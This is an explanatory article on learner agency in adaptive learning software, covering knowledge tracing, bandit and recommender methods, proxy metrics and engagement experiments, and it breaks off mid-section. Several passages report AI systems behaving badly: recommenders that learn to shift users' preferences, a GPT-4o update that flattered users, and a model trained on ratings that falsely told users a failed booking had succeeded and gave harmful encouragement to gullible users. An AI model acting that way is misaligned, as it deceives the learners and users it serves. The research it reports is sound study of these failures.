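# Learner agency in adaptive systems that optimise learning or engagement metrics

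## What is learner agency, and what do adaptive learning systems optimise?

An adaptive learning system is software that uses data about a learner to change what that learner sees. Examples include mathematics tutors that pick the next problem, language apps that schedule the next review and course platforms that suggest the next module. Laak and Aru (2024), in *AI and Personalized Learning*, point to a 1962 dissertation in which Richard Smallwood described teaching machines that would set an individual pace, repeat material until the learner had mastered it, give immediate feedback and record performance. Present-day systems use far more data and adjust their choices to raise something measurable, such as correct answers or the share of users who return the next day. Learner agency is a learner's capacity to make decisions about their own learning and to act on them. Adaptive systems can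 conflict with learner agency because they make choices that a learner or a teacher might have made instead. This conflict is not inevitable, and since learners often choose badly, a system that chooses well may leave them knowing more.

In an ordinary session with a learning app, the learner, her teacher, the designers and the software each make some of the decisions. Maya, an invented twelve-year-old, opens a maths app at home on a Tuesday evening and finds an exercise on adding fractions. Her teacher assigned fractions to the whole class, but the software chose addition with unlike denominators and set the difficulty based on her earlier answers. Maya can press a button for a hint when she gets stuck, but the designers decided how many hints there are, and one opens after two wrong attempts whether she wants it or not. She then answers three questions correctly, and the app marks the skill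 as mastered and moves her on to subtraction. Maya decides when to stop, while a progress bar shows 80 per cent. She will also decide whether to come back on Wednesday, after the software sends a reminder at the hour when she usually responds.

These decisions differ in who has authority over them. *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec, 2026) defines decision authority as the power to start, refuse or override an action, and its Agency Allocation Framework is a procedure for recording who has that power. Maya has authority over stopping. She can start a hint but cannot refuse one. She has no authority over the move to subtraction, though her teacher might, if the app lets teachers reopen a skill. A learner in difficulty could also ask a family member, check a textbook or take a break, but the paper notes that tutoring software typically leaves out these options.

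### What counts as agency

The educational psychologist Garvin Brod describes agency as learners' capacities to make decisions and to enact them (summarised in Voysey, Vizgirda and colleagues, 2026, *Agency in Child–AI Interaction*). On this account, the authority to choose is not enough. If the app offered Maya a menu of forty skills whose names meant nothing to her, she would have little basis for a good decision. If she knew what she needed but the menu did not contain it, she could not act on her decision.

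The options must also make a difference, unlike in an app that lets a child choose only the colour of a cartoon guide. In *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI*, Fan, Wong and colleagues (2026) argue that agency requires more than access to choices. Learners must be able to reject a recommendation, and doing so must change what the system does next. They also distinguish control over how the task proceeds (task agency), which thinking to do oneself (cognitive agency), and how and when the software steps in (interaction agency). A learner can easily have one kind of agency without another. For example, Maya could have full control of her pace but still rely on hints to work out the fractions.

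A study of much younger children clearly shows deciding and enacting. Voysey and colleagues describe how 25 American children aged three to five used a video app that asked them to build a playlist, set how long they would watch and choose what to do afterwards. When one child's mother jokingly suggested cleaning the living room next, the child replied, "No, I picked play outside". Agency is much harder to see in a learner who goes along with the software. In another study from the same review, a child copied out a story that an AI system had written and asked why anyone would change it. The child may have judged the story good or may have given up, and a log of clicks would look the same in both cases.

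Researchers have not agreed on a definition of learner agency. *Generative AI, Cognitive Offloading, and Learner Agency in Higher Education*, a scoping review of 123 studies, found several overlapping conceptions but no consensus. Of the 25 studies of children and AI that Voysey and colleagues examined, nine explicitly defined agency, autonomy or empowerment, and many used the words interchangeably. Recent position papers are more consistent. In *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education*, a report from a multidisciplinary workshop, Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2026) define human agency by intentional action, informed choice, meaningful control and influence over events. Fan and colleagues and Borchers and colleagues give similar definitions, but Olga Viberg co-wrote all three papers, so the agreement is less independent than it looks. Most of this work fits a definition of learner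 agency as a learner's capacity to make decisions about their own learning, with real alternatives to choose from, and to act on those decisions.

### Engagement, self-regulation and autonomy

Engagement, meaning observable participation, is the related idea most easily mistaken for agency, because software records it automatically. Borchers and colleagues point out that learners can click, respond and persist while exercising little intentional control over what they are doing or why. Conversely, a student who puts off an assignment may be following a sensible plan. In Maya's case, the software would record the same twenty minutes of activity whether she chose fractions because of a test on Thursday or just did what appeared.

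Self-regulated learning is planning, monitoring and evaluating one's own study. A learner can be good at these activities without having the authority to act on the results. Suppose Maya notices, after her third correct answer, that she has been copying a procedure she does not understand. She has monitored her learning accurately, but the app has already moved on to subtraction, so her insight doesn't change what she studies next. Software can also take over the activities themselves, by setting the plan and announcing when the learner is ready. Borchers and colleagues observe that theories of self-regulation were not built for that situation.

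Weydner-Volkmann and Bär (2024), in *Student Autonomy and Learning Analytics*, argue that a student who skilfully adjusts their study to reach targets set by others is not thereby autonomous. Asking students for their own goals does not fully solve this problem, since they may repeat expectations they have absorbed, such as getting good grades, not dropping out and finishing quickly. But everyone's goals come from somewhere, so taken to its conclusion, this objection would mean that nobody is autonomous. Weydner-Volkmann and Bär accept this and follow the philosopher Beate Rössler in treating autonomy as something people exercise within limits. People lose it in practice when too many circumstances stand against their own judgement or when they have too few feasible and desirable options.

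Psychologists use "autonomy" in a different sense. In self-determination theory, a theory of motivation, it means choice that a person endorses as their own. A pupil who trusts her teacher's revision plan and follows it gladly has autonomy in this sense, although she decided very little. A learner who opens an app every night only because she dreads losing her streak, the app's count of consecutive days of use, has authority over opening it but may not endorse doing so. A questionnaire about feeling in control therefore measures something different from a record of who could override which decisions, and the two can give different results.

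### Why agency might be worth having

One reason for giving learners agency is that it may improve learning. Learners know things about themselves that the software does not, such as what confused them in class that morning, and people tend to work harder at what they have chosen. But the opposing case is strong. Laak and Aru want more learner agency, yet they cite consistent findings that people without good self-regulation skills overwhelmingly choose the least effective ways of studying. If a system picks exercises better than the learner would, the goal of improving learning counts against agency.

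Another reason agency might matter is that deciding what to study is a skill that needs practice. Viberg and colleagues report a warning that reduced agency may weaken the thinking and self-monitoring skills on which lifelong learning depends. Laak and Aru illustrate this concern with a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who reared two kittens in darkness and let them see only while inside a carousel. One kitten could move by itself, while the apparatus carried the other in a basket. Only the kitten that moved itself developed normal vision. Laak and Aru imagine two learners in the kittens' places. This vivid analogy proves nothing about maths apps. The second kitten had no other visual experience, whereas Maya can make decisions during the rest of her week. Researchers could test whether the skill really declines by taking the software away and watching what learners do.

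The remaining reason is that people are owed a say in their own lives, whether or not it improves their marks. Weydner-Volkmann and Bär present Rössler as holding that autonomy is a fundamental value of liberal democratic societies, tied to the idea of leading a good life of one's own. On that view, taking a decision away from a learner needs a justification even when scores go up. How strong the justification must be surely depends on age. A university student choosing a degree course has a claim that a six-year-old choosing between counting games does not, and adults limit children's control for good reasons, such as protecting them from harm.

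Test scores are evidence only about the first of these claims, that agency improves learning. If pupils who chose their own exercises scored two points lower in a trial than pupils whose exercises the software chose, that result would count against the claim. Without a follow-up, it would not show how well either group could plan its own revision a year later. It also could not settle whether the pupils were owed a choice, although it would show how much having one lowered their scores, and a loss of two points is easier to accept than a loss of twenty.

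The comparison also needs a realistic starting point. Viberg and colleagues acknowledge that in many school systems, rigid curricula and high-stakes testing limit pupils' and teachers' influence over what and how they learn. An app that selects the next fraction problem for Maya may be replacing a worksheet that thirty children would have done at the same pace. In that case the software has taken over a decision that her teacher used to make, and Maya may even have gained a little control over her pace.

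### The loop of measuring, estimating and choosing

Laak and Aru describe adaptive systems as typically having three parts. A content model maps the skills in a subject and how they depend on one another. A student model estimates what the learner knows. A pedagogical model contains the rules for choosing what comes next. The software uses these models in a loop. It measures something, such as whether Maya's answer was right, updates its estimate of what she knows, chooses an exercise, a hint or a reminder, and then measures what she does next.

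Weydner-Volkmann and Bär compare this kind of self-regulation to an air conditioner that holds a room at a target temperature, heating or cooling as the sensor readings change. Machine learning also lets the system revise its own rules for reacting to a reading. An air conditioner that learns a household's habits will reach 21 degrees more efficiently, but it will keep aiming for 21 degrees until a person changes the setting. In an adaptive learning system, the designers or the company that employs them usually set the target.

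The loop can work very well for the target it optimises. Laak and Aru cite a meta-analysis in which students who used tutoring systems for physics and medical practice did as well on later tests as students with one-to-one human tutors. That is a serious argument for letting the software choose in a school that can't afford a tutor for each child.

### A worked example of knowledge tracing

The estimating step often uses knowledge tracing, which turns a learner's answers into a probability that they have learned a skill. The best-known version, Bayesian knowledge tracing, needs four numbers. Suppose that for Maya and the addition of fractions they are these:

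- The prior, 0.40, is the probability that she already knows the skill.
- The slip rate, 0.10, is the probability that someone who knows it answers wrongly.
- The guess rate, 0.20, is the probability that someone who doesn't know it answers correctly.
- The learning rate, 0.10, is the probability that someone who doesn't know it picks it up from one exercise.

Write P for the current estimate. After a correct answer the system first asks how likely it is that the answer came from knowledge and not from a guess:

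P(known, given a correct answer) = P × (1 − slip) ÷ [P × (1 − slip) + (1 − P) × guess]

It then allows for the chance that the exercise itself taught her something:

new P = P(known, given the answer) + [1 − P(known, given the answer)] × learning rate

For the first correct answer, the numerator is 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 and the denominator is 0.36 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.48, which gives 0.75. Adding a tenth of the remaining 0.25 gives 0.775, the starting point for the next question.

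| Correct answer | Estimate before | After weighing the answer | After allowing for learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.750 | 0.775 |
| 2 | 0.775 | 0.939 | 0.945 |
| 3 | 0.945 | 0.987 | 0.989 |

Many systems treat an estimate of 0.95 as mastery, so Maya's third correct answer ends the topic. Her estimate after the second was 0.945. If the designers had set the threshold at 0.94, she would have moved on one exercise earlier, with no difference in what she knew.

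A wrong answer changes the estimate more than a correct one, because a correct answer multiplies the odds that Maya knows the skill by 4.5 (0.90 divided by 0.20), while a wrong answer divides them by eight (0.80 divided by 0.10). The formula for a wrong answer is the same, with slip in place of 1 − slip and 1 − guess in place of guess. If Maya had got the third question wrong, her estimate would have dropped from 0.945 to about 0.716, and she would have needed two more correct answers to reach the threshold. With a slip rate of 0.10, even learners who already know the skill get three in a row right only 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so about 27 in every 100 of them must do extra exercises.

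That is a small drawback, and a human teacher might well do worse. But the learner can't tell the model "I know this, I misread the question" unless the designers have provided a way to do so. Open learner models are one attempt at this. They show learners the estimates of what they know and sometimes let them change those estimates. The model also has no term for wanting to stay with a topic for its own sake.

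### How the system picks the next thing

Knowledge tracing estimates how likely a learner is to have mastered a skill, and the system needs a separate method to choose the next exercise from that estimate. The simplest is to keep giving exercises on a skill until the estimate passes 0.95. Two more flexible methods are common in software generally.

A bandit algorithm tries several options and shifts towards those with the highest measured reward. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit", a slot machine, and a gambler who doesn't know which machine in a row pays best. Suppose the app has three possible hints for Maya's problem: a worked example, a leading question and a short video. It shows each to 100 learners and records how many get the next problem right: 70 after the worked example, 62 after the question and 55 after the video. From then on the app might show the worked example to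 nine learners in ten and keep testing the other two hints on the rest, in case the early results were luck. Which hint the algorithm favours depends on what the designers count as a reward. If they count a success when the learner stays another ten minutes, the video might score highest, and the same algorithm would show it to nearly everyone.

A recommender system ranks items by predicted response. It compares Maya's history with those of many other learners and predicts, for each of perhaps 400 lessons, how likely she is to open it, finish it or rate it highly. The top three appear on her home screen. Maya still chooses, and she can search for something else if the app has a search box, but the ranking determines which lessons she sees without looking for them.

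### What the numbers stand for

All of these methods need a number to raise, and the thing that parents, teachers and learners actually want (lasting understanding, usable years later in a setting nobody planned for) does not arrive in time to guide tomorrow's exercise. So designers optimise a proxy metric, a measurable quantity in place of the thing wanted. These are the usual ones:

| Proxy metric | What the software records | What designers hope it reflects |
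|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Share of answers that are right, often just the next one | Understanding |
| Mastery | Skills whose estimate has passed a threshold such as 0.95 | Secure command of a skill |
| Speed | Time per exercise, or score gained per hour | Efficient teaching |
| Completion | Share of learners who finish a lesson or course | Having covered the material |
| Minutes | Time in the app or on a task | Effort |
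| Next-day return | Share of users who open the app again the following day | A study habit |
| User ratings | Stars, thumbs or survey answers | Usefulness to the learner |

Correctness, mastery and speed are the metrics closest to learning, and researchers studying adaptive systems rely on them heavily. Laak and Aru find that studies usually judge these systems by efficiency, meaning the gain from pre-test to post-test in a given time, and that only a fraction measure outcomes such as higher-order thinking or collaboration. Even correctness can mislead, because performance during practice is different from lasting learning, a distinction Laak and Aru take from a review by Nicholas Soderstrom and Robert Bjork. Repeating the same material raises performance on the day without improving long-term learning, while conditions that produce more errors during practice can improve retention. A system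 that maximised Maya's correct answers on Tuesday could therefore prepare her poorly for her test in June.

Minutes and next-day return are engagement metrics, and completion is similar. These metrics are appealing because they are easy to collect from millions of users and designers can run experiments on them within days. Engagement also predicts short-term learning outcomes, according to Borchers and colleagues. Practice helps people learn, and they have to open the app to practise. A learner can score well on all seven metrics without making a single consequential decision about what to study.

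## How can optimising a measure take choices away from a learner?

As an adaptive system gets better at raising its proxy metric, it can remove decisions the learner might have made, even if nobody intended this. This can happen in at least five ways. Most of the theory comes from research on social media feeds and chatbots, so some of it fits a maths app poorly.

### When the measure and the goal come apart

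Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, the share of learners who return the next day may be a fair sign of how well they are studying before anyone optimises it, since people who are making progress tend to come back. But reminders, streaks and easy exercises also bring people back. An algorithm optimising the return rate will find those too, making a high rate weaker evidence of learning.

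An invented example shows how large the gap can be. An app has two activities. Activity A teaches 0.2 units of material per session, and 90 per cent of learners return the next day. Activity B teaches 1.0 unit, and 80 per cent return. Suppose the app gives each learner the same activity every day, and anyone who misses a day never comes back. If r is the return rate, the expected number of sessions over ten days is

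1 + r + r² + … + r⁹ = (1 − r¹⁰) ÷ (1 − r)

| Activity | Return rate | Expected sessions | Units per session | Units learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 6.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| B | 80% | 4.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| B, if few return | 20% | 1.25 | 1.0 | 1.25 |

Software that maximises sessions will pick A, and learners will learn less than a third as much as they would have with B. A learner who wanted to get through the material quickly would presumably have chosen B, but the app never offers her the choice.

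In the last row, B is so hard or dull that only 20 per cent return, so the more engaging activity, A, is also better for learning. The two activities teach the same amount when about 23 per cent return after B. To know which activity teaches more, designers have to measure learning per session, which a log of visits does not record. The return rates are also averages. A determined learner who would come back every day regardless would learn ten units from B and two from A, so A is worse for her even if it suits most people.

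Correct answers are open to the same problem, because psychologists have observed a gap between performance during practice and lasting learning. Suppose Maya does twelve fraction subtractions in a row. By the third, she no longer has to work out which procedure to use, so her answers are quick and mostly right. If the app mixed subtraction with addition and division, she would have to choose the procedure each time. She would make more mistakes today, but she would practise a skill that her test in June requires. An optimiser that counts the next correct answer as a success will favour the twelve subtractions. Letting Maya decide would not necessarily help, since quick, correct answers can also lead her to overestimate how much she has learned.

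Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, prove that engagement can mislead even a company that only wants to make its users happy. In their model, a user goes through a stream of items, such as videos or posts. After each item there is a probability p that an impulsive side of her carries on automatically. Otherwise a deliberate side decides whether to stay. The deliberate side remains interested after each item with probability q. While that interest lasts, each item is worth v to her, and the time it takes is always worth W elsewhere. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberate side's preferences as what the user really wants. As long as she chooses to visit at all, they find that

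expected items = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

expected value to her = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

In each line, the first term covers the items she wanted, and the second covers the items she went on to because she didn't stop. The table applies the formulas with illustrative values of v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Expected items | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 5 |
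| More compulsive | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| More lasting interest | 0 | 0.89 | 9 | 9 |
| More compulsive still | 0.83 | 0.80 | 10 | 0 |

A company that sees sessions grow from five items to nine cannot tell from session length whether its users are much better or much worse off. If it keeps making the content more compulsive, sessions lengthen until the visit is worth nothing to the user, and after that she stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement in this way leads exactly to the point of zero value. This also holds when more compulsive content is somewhat more valuable, although engagement and value can then rise together for a while.

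The model assumes that users correctly judge what a visit is worth to them, and it describes overconsumption. The paper's analogy is eating potato chips at a party while hoping the host won't refill the bowl. Studying often involves the opposite conflict. A student who wants to pass an exam may close the app on impulse because the sofa looks more appealing, and a feature that makes it harder to stop would help her do what she really wants. Designers can't tell from session length which of these conflicts a user has.

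### Activities that disappear

Software that learns from results can permanently stop offering an activity. If an activity does badly in its first few trials, it gets a low score and the software stops showing it, so no new results can raise the score. This can happen with any method that stops trying low-scoring activities, but how often it happens in learning apps has to be measured separately.

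*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses such a method as a baseline in a simulated news feed. The method picks political articles at random for the first 10 of 30 recommendations, then always recommends from the source with the best average so far. After the first 10, only the average of the source it is showing changes.

Suppose a maths app can give Maya word problems, which would help her 60 per cent of the time, or drills, which would help 50 per cent of the time. The app tries each five times. Drills succeed three times, but word problems succeed only once. (The chance of one success or none is about 9 per cent.) The app now shows only drills, whose average drifts towards 50 per cent and will almost certainly never fall to the 20 per cent recorded for word problems. Maya has lost the activity that suited her better, and the app's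 later data will not show the mistake.

A well-designed bandit algorithm avoids this by occasionally testing the alternatives, but this protects the average learner better than unusual ones. If word problems suit one learner in twenty and the app keeps a single score for everybody, more data will only confirm that drills do better on average. A button that let Maya ask for word problems would help her in a way that more testing would not. Preferences can also change for reasons unrelated to the software. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics of her own accord but seldom sees political content because the system relies on an outdated model of her.

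Verghis, Jose and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond personalization* that "self-looping" personalisation narrows learners' intellectual horizons. A self-looping system infers from past scores and clicks what a learner likes and can do, then keeps offering more of it. They expect the result to resemble the echo chambers of social media. This is an argument by analogy in an opinion article, and they acknowledge that they did no empirical fieldwork. The analogy also fits some systems better than others. Software that ranks lessons by predicted clicks might well favour the familiar, but knowledge tracing tends to move a learner away from skills she has mastered and towards the ones she gets wrong.

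To support the claim, researchers would need to record the range of topics that learners see and choose over several months. They would need to randomly assign learners to either personalised recommendations or a fixed curriculum and compare the two groups, since a fixed curriculum can be narrow too. They would also need to track what learners choose after the recommendations stop, because a term spent mostly on fractions may be what a learner needed, but a lasting reluctance to try anything unfamiliar would be a loss. Verghis and colleagues themselves call for platform logs, interviews, classroom observation and comparisons across platforms.

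### Defaults and rankings that decide

A learner can have every option available and still follow the path the designers laid out. If the next lesson starts automatically, Maya has to act to avoid it. If her home screen shows three lessons, she will probably open one of them. Choice architecture is the way a system presents options, including defaults, order, friction and explanations. Borchers and colleagues cite studies in which even the order of course materials or the timing of deadlines influenced what learners did.

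Researchers have observed that presentation changes behaviour, but it is harder to establish whether this reduces agency. Learners may accept a recommendation because it appears to rest on data about them, or just to save effort. Borchers and colleagues call the extent of any loss of agency an open empirical question. Following a default can be a sensible decision, since some lesson has to come first. A learner who trusts the order of a course and saves her attention for the maths has given up little. Designers could test how strongly a default influences choices by randomly splitting their learners into two halves and giving each half a different default. If most people in both halves follow the default they were given, the designers have in effect made the decision for them.

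Ranking lessons by clicks creates another problem, because a lesson's position affects how many clicks it gets. Suppose learners like two lessons equally, but out of 100 visits the one at the top of the screen gets 60 clicks and the one below it gets 20, purely because of their positions. Software that treats clicks as preferences will score the first lesson three times as high and keep it at the top, so the effect of placement is recorded as the learners' preference. Designers can correct for this by occasionally swapping the positions.

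More is at stake when a choice is hard to reverse. Borchers and colleagues warn that systems that optimise predicted success may steer some learners onto safer paths and away from advanced material. For example, a student might have a 55 per cent chance of passing advanced maths and a 90 per cent chance of passing the standard course. Software that optimises for passing will always recommend the standard course, but she may want to study engineering and think the risk is worth taking. The software has no record of that ambition unless someone asks her, and by the time she needs the advanced course, it may be closed to her.

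### Changing what the learner wants

Software that maximises engagement over weeks or months can also increase it by showing content that gets little engagement today but changes the user so that later content gets more.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Their users gradually adjusted their preferences towards the content they expected to see, because it is more satisfying to like what is on offer. The researchers also made users with certain tastes choose more predictably, which made those users easier to satisfy. They then trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise long-term engagement. They scored the items users picked against three sets of preferences: the users' current ones, their initial ones, and those they would have developed under random recommendations.

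| Preferences used for scoring | Short-term recommender | Long-term recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Current (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-term recommender achieved more engagement by shifting users' preferences towards ones that were easy to satisfy. The items those users ended up choosing had about zero value when judged by their initial preferences. The short-term recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less. A penalty for moving users away from their earlier preferences reduced this shift but also lowered engagement somewhat.

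Kasirzadeh and Evans use a causal diagram to explain the incentive. A recommendation can affect a user's opinions, which affect what she clicks later, and the system is rewarded for clicks. If influencing opinions raises the reward, a system that learns by trial and error can learn to do so. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. By their definition, a system exploits tampering if it makes a recommendation that it would not have learned to make in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences.

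Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the idea on simulated users who receive 30 recommendations from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. One user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking each of the others, so the system loses 0.3 expected clicks each time it shows a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one. But the simulation includes a polarising effect, based loosely on studies of social media, in which articles from the opposing side make users keener on their own. If eight right-wing articles raised this user's chance of clicking left-wing ones to 75 per cent, the simulation's maximum, the system would lose 2.4 clicks and gain about 5 over the next fifteen recommendations. The learning algorithm found this strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's side, the second quarter showing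 mostly articles from the other side, and the remaining half showing articles the user was now more likely to click. It used the same strategy on right-wing users, with the sides reversed, but did not try to shift centrists because it could not gain clicks overall by doing so.

The simple comparison method, with its ten random recommendations, earned similar rewards. The manipulation therefore brought little benefit, but the algorithm settled on it even after repeated retraining.

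Both simulations show that an optimiser can exploit a way of changing people's preferences if one exists. They do not show that one exists for real users, because the researchers wrote the rules for how the simulated users' preferences change. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which the incentive would have an effect, and that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of this kind happens in practice.

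Neither simulation involves learners, and in education a change in preferences is often the aim. Teachers hope that a pupil who hates fractions in September will like them by June, and a score based on her September preferences would count that as damage. An app that maximises total sessions over a year might cause a more worrying change, by making learners fond of two-minute exercises with instant praise and impatient with anything longer. An app that maximises only next-day return has less to gain from this change, but could cause it by accident. Researchers could test for this by randomly assigning learners to two versions of an app for several months and then offering everyone the same choice between short and long tasks.

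### Training on approval

Many learners now get explanations from language models, which companies train partly on people's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. That prediction becomes the reward, and further training makes answers with high rewards more likely. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the language model may learn to agree with their mistakes, which researchers call sycophancy.

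A tutor that goes along with a learner doesn't necessarily give her more control. Suppose Maya adds the tops and the bottoms of two fractions and writes that ½ + ⅓ = ⅖, and the tutor tells her she is right. She can still choose to move on to the next topic, but she lacks the information that would have led her to stay.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove when training of this kind makes the problem worse. In an idealised version of the process, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model initially agrees with Maya's mistake 30 per cent of the time and corrects it 70 per cent of the time, and that agreeing earns a reward of 1 and correcting earns 0. These numbers are invented. With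 β = 1, the share of agreeing answers becomes

0.3e ÷ (0.3e + 0.7) ≈ 54 per cent

With β = 2, the share rises to 76 per cent. If correcting earns 1 and agreeing earns 0, the share falls to 14 per cent at β = 1. The same training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which answers get the high rewards.

The proof assumes unlimited feedback data and perfect optimisation, so Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models. For each question that contained a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing answers got the higher average reward. When the researchers generated more answers to those questions and kept only the one with the highest reward, sycophancy became more common. On the remaining questions, the same procedure made it rarer.

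Something similar seems to have happened in a real product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which the company released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. It included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably contributed by weakening the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company had changed other things at the same time, including the model's use of memory, so the effect of the ratings can't be isolated. The episode is still a good example of Goodhart's law. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI released it because of their reactions.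 In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In another task, only 2 per cent of the simulated users were gullible enough to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from background information and gave them that encouragement, while behaving well with everyone else. None of the tasks involved tutoring, and other language models played the users. Still, a company that checks its tutor by average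 ratings could easily miss similar treatment of 2 per cent of its learners, which is 200 people on a platform with 10,000.

Optimising for approval doesn't fully explain sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from before, during and after the later stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text shifted towards a wrong answer when the question included someone's claim that it was right, and they shifted further for a professor than for an unreliable source. When a user objected that an answer seemed wrong, these models mostly kept to it, while every model with later training dropped correct answers more often. Some of those later models had learned to imitate example answers but had not yet been trained on preferences, so optimising for approval can't be the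 whole explanation for this behaviour either.

Some evidence comes from tutoring itself. *Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) found that a student's suggested answer could raise or lower the accuracy of GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, by as much as 15 per cent, and that more capable models tended to be less affected. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tested two stronger models from late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, by giving them a student's misconception and then having the student push back. The student might say that her notes proved her right, beg not to be told that she was wrong, or defend the mistake with advanced jargon. The models gave way in 14.1 per cent of 4,529 replies. GPT-5.2 gave way most often to the emotional plea (18.1 per cent) and Claude to the jargon (17.9 per cent).

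These rates depend on where one draws the line between being tactful and giving in. The same two models acted as the first judges, and GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies. Kasneci and Kasneci resolved the disagreements by hand, almost always in favour of the stricter judge. Their test does not show that training on approval caused the failures, or that students learn less from a tutor that gives in. To test directly whether training on approval is the cause, researchers could train two copies of the same tutor, one on students' ratings and one on how well students do a week later without help, and count how often each copy lets a mistake stand.

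## What happens when a learning app optimises engagement?

A learning app that optimises engagement can get people to use it more. Researchers and companies have shown this in large experiments, but they have seldom measured whether those people also learned more.

### Stories matched to a child's taste

Freadom is an app for Indian children aged three to twelve learning to read in English. It offers short illustrated stories, usually with a quiz, in rows with names such as *Trending Now* and *Recommended Story*. Editors and simple rules used to fill these rows, with no personalisation. *Personalized Recommendations in EdTech* (Agrawal, Athey and colleagues, 2022) tested what happened when an algorithm personalised the *Recommended Story* row for each child.

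The algorithm predicted how far a child would get with each story. Finishing it counted as 1, starting it as 0.5, opening only the description as 0.3 and skipping it as 0. The prediction came from this formula:

predicted score = σ(child's tastes × story's traits + child's usual engagement + story's popularity + a constant)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The tastes and traits are short lists of numbers that the algorithm calculated from past reading. One pair of numbers might correspond to how funny a story is and how much the child likes funny stories. Without its first term, the formula would rank the stories in the same order for every child. Each week the app gave each child the 15 stories with the highest predictions. If a child used the row for two days without finishing any of the top three, the app removed those three.

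The researchers randomly assigned 7,750 children to either the editors' selection or the personalised one. All of them had already interacted with at least 60 stories, as had only about 15 per cent of the app's users. The table gives averages for the 3,023 children who opened the app during the two-week trial in the summer of 2021.

| Per child, over two weeks | Editors' selection | Personalised | Increase |
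|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement score, *Recommended Story* row | 0.28 | 0.45 | 60% |
| Engagement score, whole app | 3.79 | 4.32 | 14% |
| Stories finished, whole app | 1.89 | 2.25 | 19% |
| Minutes spent on finished stories, whole app | 12.65 | 15.15 | 20% |

The effect on the personalised row is clear, but the effect on the whole app is less certain and could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 28 per cent. When the researchers removed the heaviest users, the estimate was 15 per cent. The increase was also small in absolute terms, with the average child reading for an extra two and a half minutes in a fortnight. Children tried more stories per visit but did not get further with the average story.

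Almost all the benefit went to children with unusual tastes, whom the researchers defined as those who had mostly read stories outside the most popular quarter. Their engagement with the row rose by 0.33 points, while other children's rose by 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. Heavy users of the app also gained more, because the algorithm had more data about them, though heavy users with popular tastes gained nothing.

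This result complicates the worry that personalisation narrows what learners see. The editors had chosen for a typical child, so a child with unusual tastes had to search past the top of the list. Personalisation moved stories she liked nearer the top, and she could still choose any other story in the app. Software had replaced the editors' selection, and she arguably had better options as a result. However, the researchers tracked how popular the recommended stories were, which doesn't show how varied each child's reading was. They cite an experiment on the music service Spotify in which personalised recommendations made people's listening less diverse.

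Agrawal and colleagues did not measure learning. They write that optimising for it would have been preferable, but that it is hard to measure accurately and the results come in slowly. The company behind Freadom assumes that children who read more of its stories will learn more, which is reasonable for reading practice. But the scoring rule gives an easy story that a child finishes twice the credit of a harder one she abandons halfway, even if the harder one taught her more words. The researchers also could not tell what the extra minutes replaced. Two more minutes in the app probably help a child's English if they replace a video game, but may not if they replace a book.

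### More sessions, lower mastery scores

A later experiment recorded both engagement and a measure of learning. Askarbekuly, Fayzrakhmanov and colleagues (2025), in *An Outcome-Based Educational Recommender System*, worked with NamazApp, which teaches beginners how to perform Muslim prayer. They first listed the skills and knowledge the course should produce, such as how to perform ablution, the ritual washing before prayer, and then linked each outcome to the exercises and quizzes that test it. A language model drafted the links, and the app's team corrected them.

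A learner's mastery of an outcome is her best result on any item that tests it, and her total mastery is the sum over all outcomes:

mastery of an outcome = highest result on any item that tests it

total mastery = sum of mastery over all outcomes

If a learner gets 0.6 on the ablution exercise and 0.9 on the ablution quiz, her mastery of ablution is 0.9. Repeating the quiz can raise this score but never lower it, and an outcome she has not attempted counts as zero.

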